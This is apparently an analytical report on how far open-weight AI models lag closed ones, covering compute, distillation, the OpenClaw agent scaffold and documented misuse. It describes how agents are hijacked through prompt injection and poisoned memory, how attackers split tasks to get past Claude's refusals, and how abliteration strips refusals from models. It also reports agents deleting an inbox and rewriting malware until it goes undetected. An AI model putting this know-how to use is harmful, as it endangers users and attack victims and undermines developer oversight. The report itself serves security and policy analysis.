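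Adjusting for all this favours the upper half of the range, though it doesn't produce a single number. For general ability, six months is more believable than three or four, because the lower figures rely on public tests or on counting a possible tie as a match. On difficult private tests, the lag may be eight months or more. The studies give conflicting results on whether the lag is growing. The LessWrong analysis found that it has grown since DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, while yaroslavvb's index and UK AISI's hacking tests show it shrinking.

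### The lag in autonomous action

When a careless operator gives an agent broad tools and no approval step, the model's ability to work through a long task by itself matters most. Its knowledge of science or mathematics is a poor guide to that ability. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a well-known test of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Opus 4.8, but stalled a third of the way through the simulated network attack.

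The network attack is the closest match among these tests, because the model has to plan and act over dozens of steps with nobody approving them. The lag of about seven months on that test is therefore the most relevant figure, at least for mid-2026. It is a rough figure because it comes from a small number of simulated networks, and breaking into computers is only one kind of long task. An agent that runs a business or manages people would need other skills, in which open-weight models may be closer or further behind.

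Older evidence points to a similar or slightly longer lag. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes about half the time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong analysis said that a November 2025 version of Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier, in February. The LessWrong analysts suspect that the lag is even longer on real work, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, but they call this speculation.

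Operators get an open-weight model a little later than these dates imply. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch, and Z.ai waited two weeks to publish GLM-5.3's. Until then, both were available only as closed models.

The lag also doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model seven months behind can still do serious harm. Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. The model worked out the flaw from each fix and built an attack on it without human help. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. In a real attack, loading a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read the files on a user's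 computer.

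## Whether the lag will last

A developer that expects about six months before an open-weight model matches its newest one is making a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which researchers measure, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower will need to catch up. The forward-looking gap depends on future computing power, talent and help from AI in research.

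Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. Anthropic predicted that other companies would take 6 to 12 months to match Claude Mythos Preview. About four months later, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched it at building complete attacks, although it remained weaker on other tests.

### Computing power

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with a tenth of the budget trains smaller models and tests fewer ideas. It can copy what richer companies have discovered, but a new training run might take three months, and richer companies can copy its ideas too. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold difference.

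Falling costs help developers who are behind. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across other tests and levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall for frontier models.

These are prices for running models. If the cost of training a model to a given level falls at a similar rate, a simple calculation gives the lag. Let the leader's budget be k times the follower's, let distillation cut the follower's costs by a factor d, and let costs fall by a factor f each year. The follower can afford the leader's level after t years, where f^t = k/d, so

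t = ln(k/d) / ln f.

| Leader's budget relative to follower's | Saving from distillation | Lag if costs fall 5-fold a year | Lag if costs fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 17 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 3-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| 30 times | 3-fold | 17 months | 12 months |

With a tenfold budget and a threefold saving, the calculated lag is close to the measured lags, but other values would also fit. The calculation leaves out growth in the follower's own budget, which would shorten the lag, and the time needed to train and release a model, which would lengthen it. In this calculation, larger training budgets widen the lag only if the leader's spending grows faster than the follower's. Tripling the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's adds six to eight months.

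The ratio may soon grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, but a US rule has restricted this since November 19, 2026.

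Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each release matches the closed models of six months earlier. Moonshot's newest model would then be nine months behind on average with six months between releases, and twelve months behind with a year between them. Other developers' releases would fill part of the gap between Moonshot's releases.

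Moonshot was already short of chips. It stopped taking new subscriptions in July because it could not meet demand for Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was also planning a significantly larger Kimi K4 and looking for more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

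The restrictions may not keep out every banned chip, however. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents, and 32 servers would not close a tenfold gap anyway. Better model design may do more to narrow the gap. The Business Times reports that on November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

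Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot's next major model is due around January 2027 if the company keeps to its usual schedule. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases a competitive model by then, its forecast was wrong. A delay until summer would fit the forecast, though it could also have other causes.

### Distillation

Through distillation, a developer that is behind can train its model on worked answers from a leader's model. This lets it avoid much of the trial and error the leader needed to develop the original skill, so it benefits from the leader's research for little more than the price of the queries.

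The answers contain only what the teacher model can already do, so a student that learned all of it would only match the teacher. To surpass it, the student has to learn from its own attempts at new tasks, which takes computing power and a reliable way to score the attempts. A follower that does this, or learns from several teachers, can overtake each teacher in particular skills.

Small models trained on a larger model's outputs also lose much of its ability. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Epoch AI reports that Qwen models trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters but only 28.9% with 1.5 billion. And a follower can't train on the outputs of a model that the leader reserves for its own staff and vetted partners.

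Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The estimate is based partly on Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

It is harder to say how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the 4 billion or so that are enough to distil R1. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000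 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. The documents show that distillation is common, but the published examples are small or involve old teacher models, so they are weak evidence of how much the best Chinese models depend on it.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Each side has an interest in its answer. In a July statement by Anthropic, which sells the models being copied, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

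GLM-5.3 is evidence for the Chinese side, at least on hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had the model practise on a larger and more varied set of tasks, many of which AI agents had built. GLM-5.3 probably gained most of its hacking skill through this practice, because American developers' filters block much of what another model would need to learn hacking from their models' outputs.

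The delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, suggests the lag may last. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, and one of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

If American companies block most distillation and the next Chinese models are still only about six months behind on private tests, the US official is wrong. In the calculation above, losing a threefold saving lengthens the lag from 6–9 months to 12–17. But the chip rule took effect while the safeguards against distillation were improving, so a longer Chinese lag in 2027 could have either cause. Mistral, a French developer that also publishes weights, faces the same safeguards but isn't subject to the rule on Chinese companies' computing power. If Mistral falls behind as well, the safeguards are the likelier cause.

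### The decision to publish

All of this affects outsiders only if some developer near the frontier publishes weights. If all such developers stopped publishing them, outsiders could only improve the models they already had.

Open-weight releases near the frontier would end only if every developer making them stopped. If five such developers each had an independent 70% chance of stopping, the chance that all five would stop would be 17%. But the chances are linked, because three of the most important publishers, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict them all at once.

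Companies have moved both toward and away from publishing their models' weights. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but keeps the strongest line, Qwen Max, closed. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, yet Meta's newer Muse Spark is closed. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually". Baidu became more open, publishing its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1. Amazon and Mistral also have new open-weight models, so publication no longer depends on China alone, but these models affect the lag only if they are at least as strong as the best Chinese ones.

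Publishing a model's weights attracts customers who think closed models cost too much. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A developer short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, can also let other companies run its model for users it can't serve. But those companies can sell the model without having paid to train it, so developers have more reason to keep a model closed when it costs more to train.

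Governments have similarly mixed interests. Beijing wants cheap AI throughout Chinese manufacturing, and published models help with that. They also give foreign companies an alternative to American suppliers. But US officials were reportedly considering in July whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, in which case the publishers would lose customers. Amodei opposes such a ban and worries more about a model that China trains in secret for its army and security services. A government that came to see its best models as tools for its army and security services would have reason to stop their publication.

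In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such abilities would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai still published the model, which it presented as a help to defenders.

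Z.ai's two-week delay in August added little to a lag of six months. It matters more as a precedent, because Z.ai accepted that a model can be too capable at hacking to publish immediately. A longer delay for a stronger model would suggest that this concern is growing. If Z.ai publishes its next flagship at launch, the August delay was probably an exception.

Moonshot deliberately limited its upgraded October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If developers publish models limited in this way, and other people can't easily train the missing skill back in, the lag in hacking could grow while the lag in general ability shrinks.

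### Faster research inside closed laboratories

The strongest argument that the lag will widen is that closed laboratories use their best models to build the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence so far. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on models, computing power and employees, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

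Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is the main public evidence that its models are improving faster. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

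In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much help the researchers must be getting from AI. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If growth in computing power accounted for a third to a half of past progress and has not sped up, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimates that the current pace takes perhaps ten times the labour. A follower could hardly hire enough people to keep up.

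Such an acceleration would take time to show in the backward-looking lag. Suppose closed laboratories doubled their pace in October 2025, while open-weight developers were six months behind and did not speed up. The lag would not change for the next six months, because the open models would be reaching levels that closed models had reached at the old pace. It would then grow by half a month every month, reaching nine months in October 2026. By then, the open-weight developers would need 18 months at their own pace to reach the closed laboratories' current level. The steady lags of spring and early summer 2026 are therefore only weak evidence that the gap is not widening.

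Epoch AI's October finding that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in hacking is better evidence. That lag is shorter than the nine months in this example, although Z.ai had trained the model specifically for such tasks. Z.ai also used agents to build training tasks, so developers who are behind get help from AI too. If they get the same help as the leaders but six months later, the lag stays at six months.

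The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a valid reading but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out.

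Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If so, the lead depends partly on secrets, and Cloutier and colleagues argue that AI companies don't keep secrets for long. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They say this time has halved with each era. Open models took about 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

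Three eras is a very small sample, and the result depends on which closed model counts as the start of each. The result also leaves out the time before a closed model's release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos 114 days before it released Fable 5, and its researchers could have used Mythos during that time.

### Three scenarios

The lag could narrow immediately if a company with a very large budget published its best model. It could also narrow if training costs fell faster than they do now. The current rate of decline isn't enough on its own, because the measured lags already reflect it.

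The lag will stay steady only if followers keep getting chips, teacher models and AI research help a few months after the leaders do. Even then, open models would keep getting more dangerous.

The lag seems somewhat more likely to widen than to narrow in 2027. The chip rule, the safeguards against distillation and faster research in closed laboratories would all either slow the followers or speed up the leaders. This forecast is a judgement about how these causes weigh against others, and a single decision to publish weights could overturn it. The thresholds in the table are rough.

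| What to watch | Narrowing | Steady | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests of long tasks, late 2027 | Under 4 months | 5 to 8 months | Over 10 months |
| Time to match the first closed model of the next era | 2 to 3 months | About 6 months | Over a year |
| Moonshot's next major model | Early 2027, close to the frontier | Early 2027, about 6 months behind | Summer 2027 or later |
| Weights of the strongest Chinese models | Public at launch | Public within weeks | Withheld |

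If the lag widens, comparing developers can help identify the cause. A chip shortage would hold back Chinese developers in particular, including those that keep their models closed. Blocked distillation would slow followers in every country. If AI-accelerated research is responsible, closed developers that use AI less in their own research should fall behind Anthropic too. If developers near the frontier stop publishing weights, the lag will grow even while their closed models keep pace.

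## Outside agent software running on closed models

Open-weight models may stay months behind the strongest publicly available closed models. But outsiders can already decide how much power to give those closed models by connecting their own agent software to them through an API.

OpenClaw is a popular open-source scaffold that people run on their own computers. Suppose a user asks it over WhatsApp to delete old newsletters from an email account. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program on the user's machine, called the gateway, gathers the message, the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and then calls the model.

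| Step | Where it happens | What the model's developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway receives the user's message | User's machine | Nothing |
| The gateway sends the message, history and tool list to the API | Between the two | All the text it sends |
| The model proposes an action, such as a command to search the mailbox | Developer's machines | The proposal, which the developer can block |
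| The gateway checks the operator's rules and may ask for approval | User's machine | Nothing |
| The gateway runs the command | User's machine | Nothing |
| The gateway sends the result to the model | Between the two | Whatever the gateway includes |

The model then proposes its next action, and the cycle continues until it replies without proposing one. The developer usually learns that an email was deleted only when the next request arrives, too late to prevent it. The developer never sets which accounts the tools can reach, how much money is in them, who may send the agent instructions or whether a person approves each command. An operator can also divide a job among models from several companies, so no developer sees all of it.

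### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Auto-GPT made this kind of loop popular in spring 2023. It asked its user to authorise actions unless the user turned on "continuous mode", as the creator of ChaosGPT did.

Models were much better by the time OpenClaw appeared. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a side project called Clawdbot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). He renamed it twice in late January 2026, the first time because Anthropic thought the name sounded too much like Claude. By March 2, other developers had made 47,700 copies of its code on the hosting site GitHub to modify or build on. Tencent built a platform for businesses on top of it.

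The software has more than 50 integrations and can use models from several companies. Users talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and Discord. It keeps a memory between conversations and can run around the clock. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having full access to the user's computer and connections to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe.

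### Approval settings

OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* explains how operators control the commands an agent runs on their machines. One setting blocks all commands, allows only those on a list, or allows everything. Another determines whether the software asks a person for approval every time, only for commands that are not on the list, or never. By default, OpenClaw allows every command and never asks, a configuration the documentation calls "YOLO mode".

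The settings are in files on the operator's machine, where the model's developer cannot read or change them. This is true even when OpenClaw reaches Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Claude Code normally has its own approval prompts, but in YOLO mode OpenClaw starts it with an option that bypasses them. Anthropic built that option for its users, and outside software can select it on their behalf.

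OpenClaw runs without an approval step unless the user turns one on, the reverse of Auto-GPT's default. The argument about careless operators assumed, for illustration, that one operator in 10,000 would give a model broad tools with no approval step. Among OpenClaw users, the share is the fraction who keep the default, presumably most of them.

It is less clear how much an approval step would add. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warned that people stop paying attention after enough of them. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reported a similar approval rate for one week of use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent asked permission before 15.8% of its actions and users approved 97.1% of the requests, so they stopped about one action in 220. In another 13.4%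 of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start.

A high approval rate suggests that a prompt before every command is a weak safeguard over a long day, though it doesn't prove that people were careless, since most actions by a coding agent are harmless. Lists of forbidden commands have limits too. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, includes among common misunderstandings the belief that blocking one deletion command prevents an agent from ever deleting files.

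Both companies have responded by having a second AI model review an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions with this review on. Anthropic could change the default for everyone who updates Claude Code, but OpenClaw's maintainers and users would have to adopt a similar review themselves.

### How many instances ran

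The Next Web reports an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running in early April 2026. That figure may come from an earlier, narrower count. A February story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, attributes the same number to the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted only copies that strangers could reach over the internet.

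Within days, either the number of exposed copies grew quickly or the counting method changed. On February 9, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SecurityScorecard had found exposed control panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. If 135,000 copies were exposed, the total number of copies was larger, because the count missed those that owners kept private. If some of the exposed copies were abandoned tests, the number in actual use could have been smaller. It is safe to conclude that there were at least tens of thousands of copies.

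Many copies of OpenClaw ran on the models of early 2026 with little supervision, and none caused a catastrophe. An agent did delete the entire inbox of a director at Meta, according to a Times of India report cited in *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026). With those models, one unsupervised agent on an ordinary person's computer evidently had a tiny chance of causing a disaster. As with ChaosGPT, this is weak evidence about stronger models.

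### What security studies found

Most studies of OpenClaw have examined a different danger, that someone else takes over the agent. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the instances it had found by February 9 as vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let a stranger run programs on the machine. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate risk is "not autonomy, but access and exposed infrastructure".

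An attacker who takes over an agent gets every account and permission that its operator granted, so broader access lets the attacker do more damage. Anthropic has since listed OpenClaw deployments among the targets of opportunistic hackers, who plant text that the agent mistakes for instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested 12 attacks on a live copy of OpenClaw, running it in turn on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They focused on what the agent stores between sessions, which they divide into capabilities, identity and knowledge. An attacker can corrupt each in a different way, and the corrupted material then influences the agent's later work. The problem was not limited to one company's model, so they conclude that the weaknesses are inherent in the agent's architecture.

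*From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) also found critical weaknesses at several stages of OpenClaw's operation. Attacks could spread from one stage to the next and build up over long interactions. It concludes that protections in the prompt may not be enough. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, also identifies malicious skills as a danger. Skills are add-ons that extend what the agent can do, and an operator who installs one may be giving the agent instructions that neither the operator nor the model's developer has read.

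A better model could still help, as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking in CAISI's tests suggests. But the model's developer can't repair an exposed control panel or remove a malicious skill.

Outsiders often know little about the safety of commercial agents either. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first public database of deployed agents, *The AI Agent Index*, from public documents and correspondence with developers. They found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information on safety and risk management. The index's successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents and treats autonomy and control as a separate category from safety.

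Documentation would not by itself solve the problem. OpenClaw documents its approval system in great detail, including the fact that it is off.

### The dispute over subscriptions

Anthropic sells access to Claude mainly through subscriptions and its API. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and is meant for a person using Anthropic's own products, while API customers pay for each token. Heavy users can pay far less with a subscription, so developers of outside agents wanted to let their users connect using a subscription login.

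Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version for most of Europe, already forbade automated access except through an API key or with explicit permission. In January 2026 the company began enforcing this restriction with technical blocks, and outside tools such as OpenCode and Clawdbot stopped working with subscription logins. According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026), an Anthropic employee said that the API was the supported route and that the company had lifted bans on affected accounts. OpenCode quickly added support for ChatGPT subscriptions with OpenAI's help.

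OpenClaw users nevertheless kept running agents on Claude subscriptions until Anthropic stopped covering this use on April 4. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason, saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

The prices make this explanation believable. The Next Web estimates that an OpenClaw agent working for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices. The most expensive Claude subscription cost $200 a month, so one such day could use tokens worth 5 to 25 months of subscription fees.

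The structure of the loop adds to the cost because each request resends the history of the job so far. Anthropic's products save money through prompt caching, which stores text that the model has already processed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that outside tools often failed to use it.

Steinberger suspected another motive. He had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, which promised to keep supporting OpenClaw. After the cut-off, he accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He and an investor in the project had tried to talk Anthropic out of the cut-off, but won only a week's delay.

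Anthropic had a commercial interest in moving people to Claude Code, which remained part of the subscription. But The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Cherny contributed improvements to OpenClaw's caching, which lowered costs for people who moved to the API. Anthropic is unlikely to have done this if it only wanted to destroy a rival. Capacity and competition could both have motivated the decision, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

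Users could keep running OpenClaw with Claude if they bought an API key or paid for "extra usage" on top of a subscription, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee and offered refunds. An operator who paid could run the same agent with the same tools and with approvals still off. Anthropic presented the change as a way to manage demand, not as a limit on what agents may do.

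### The policy after April

Anthropic soon relaxed the policy. On April 21, ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) reported OpenClaw's statement that Anthropic's staff had permitted it to work through Claude Code. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents and other automated use, charged at API prices. Some developers complained that the credit bought far less than a subscription had. Anthropic suspended the credit plan on June 15. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, use through third-party apps still counts against a subscription's ordinary limits.

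The rules now depend on how the software connects. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page says that outside developers may not offer Claude logins in their own apps or send requests through their users' subscriptions, but users may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw's guide to Anthropic's models accordingly lets users connect through their installed copy of Claude Code, which uses the subscription, or through an API key, which charges by the token. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reported that Pi, a tool that used the Claude login directly, warned its users that they would pay by the token.

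These distinctions can be hard to enforce. OpenClaw's guide also describes requests that use a long-lived token from a user's Claude Code login. These requests include a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic checks before serving newer models. If Anthropic rejects the version as too old, OpenClaw retries with the number given in the rejection. A developer that relies on what outside software reports about itself can therefore be wrong about what is connected to its model.

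Anthropic has kept looking for ways to charge for this use. TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算* reports that in November it began testing a system that lets people pay for outside apps from their own Claude accounts. Users can set a monthly spending limit for each app, up to $50 for apps still in testing. The limit restricts how long an agent can work, because the agent cannot call the model once the money runs out, but it doesn't restrict what the agent may do before then.

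Price can reduce the number of careless operators in the same way. A hobbyist facing a bill of $1,000 a day will probably switch the agent off or give it less to do. A company with a large budget can ignore the price, and it probably has more valuable accounts for the agent to use. A higher price therefore mainly limits agents that had been given little power.

### Moving agents to open-weight models

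Operators who lose cheap access to a closed model can replace the model, because it is separate from the scaffold. On March 27, just over a week before the cut-off, the hosting company Hugging Face published a guide to doing this, *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026). It offers two routes, and each takes only a few commands.

On the first route, OpenClaw sends its requests to an open-weight model run by another company. The guide recommends GLM-5 from Z.ai. On the second, the user downloads a smaller model, a version of Qwen3.5 that works on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The guide suggests that users give its web address to Claude Code or another agent and ask for help with the move, so they don't have to enter the commands themselves.

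On the first route, the hosting company can still see requests and close accounts, but the second involves no outside company. In both cases the agent keeps its memory, tools and approval settings, so changing the model does not change the permissions the operator has given the agent.

A restriction on a closed model can therefore push some operators towards models that nobody controls. The number of people who moved is unknown. Axios mentions that some users were exploring local models, but a small local model in spring 2026 was much weaker than Claude. Many users presumably paid or switched to another closed provider. OpenCode's users, for example, had gained access to ChatGPT in January.

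Some operators have switched from outside agent software to a service run by the model's developer. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) summarises an account by the company Every, which had been running dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. Constant crashes and expired logins took up so much of its engineers' time that it moved to a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's infrastructure. Developers may therefore regain more control by offering convenience than by imposing any rule about logins.

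Users can also separate a developer's scaffold from the developer's models. According to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*, some programmers run Anthropic's agent with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI. Safeguards built into the scaffold then apply to another company's model, while the developer's own model may be running elsewhere without them.

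### Detection and bans

A closed provider can still act against outside agents by reading their requests. According to OpenClaw's guide, an older model answers some hacking requests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines, as with Fable 5. The operator's approval settings don't affect this.

Detecting a campaign of misuse is harder than declining a single harmful request. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and breached a small number. They split the work into pieces that looked innocent and told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, then spent about ten days establishing its extent and banning accounts as it identified them.

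The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that state agencies, criminals and lone individuals now use AI to carry out attacks in much the same way. Scaffolds that anyone can download, such as PentAGI, reproduce much of the software involved. In most of the hacking cases, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI agents did or coordinated the work in between.

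In one case, which Anthropic links to Russian state hackers, AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the operation after the hackers had taken this data.

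Banning accounts is also difficult because attackers can use stolen API keys. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters group stole keys from the companies they attacked, and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a legitimate customer, so its history gave no reason for suspicion, and checking the customer's identity would not have helped. The same hackers once went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a provider that takes three weeks to close an account leaves time for many such intrusions.

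Bans still have some value because the attackers have to find new access. Anthropic also says it used each case to improve its safeguards and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accounts because it sells closed models, and stories of detected criminals suggest that keeping models closed works. The company also chose which cases to publish, and describes them as its most notable, not as typical. Its report includes only the cases it found, so it can't show what share of misuse the company catches.

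Anthropic says that, apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking. But Fable 5 launched in June and was then suspended, so it was generally available for only about nine weeks of the period. Attackers may have had too little time to adopt it, or Anthropic may have failed to detect those who did.

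Other details are easier to trust because they embarrass Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to invent a three-week delay or exaggerate how much Claude helped Russian spies. Microsoft also published a report in July on the method the same hackers used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi. The report is evidence that the operation existed, but not that Claude was involved.

All of these cases involve people who meant to do harm. A careless operator is harder to detect, because requests to sort email or repair a program look the same whether or not anyone is approving the agent's actions. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf, but they don't help the company detect an unsupervised agent before it does something suspicious.

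## What people have done with downloaded models

Anthropic could describe the hackers it banned because their requests passed through its computers. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer has no record of their requests. Outsiders learn about this use from download counts, modified models that people publish, and investigations of attacks.

### Downloads and modified models

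OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Downloads don't show how many people use the model, because a program that sets up a new rented machine every morning may download it thirty times a month, while a company may download it once for thousands of employees.

Some people modify a model and publish the result. Abliteration is now the most common way to remove refusals from models on Hugging Face. It builds on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery determined whether the model refused a request. Removing that part made models much less likely to refuse. A free tool called Heretic removes refusals automatically. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist used it on Meta's Llama 3.3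 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

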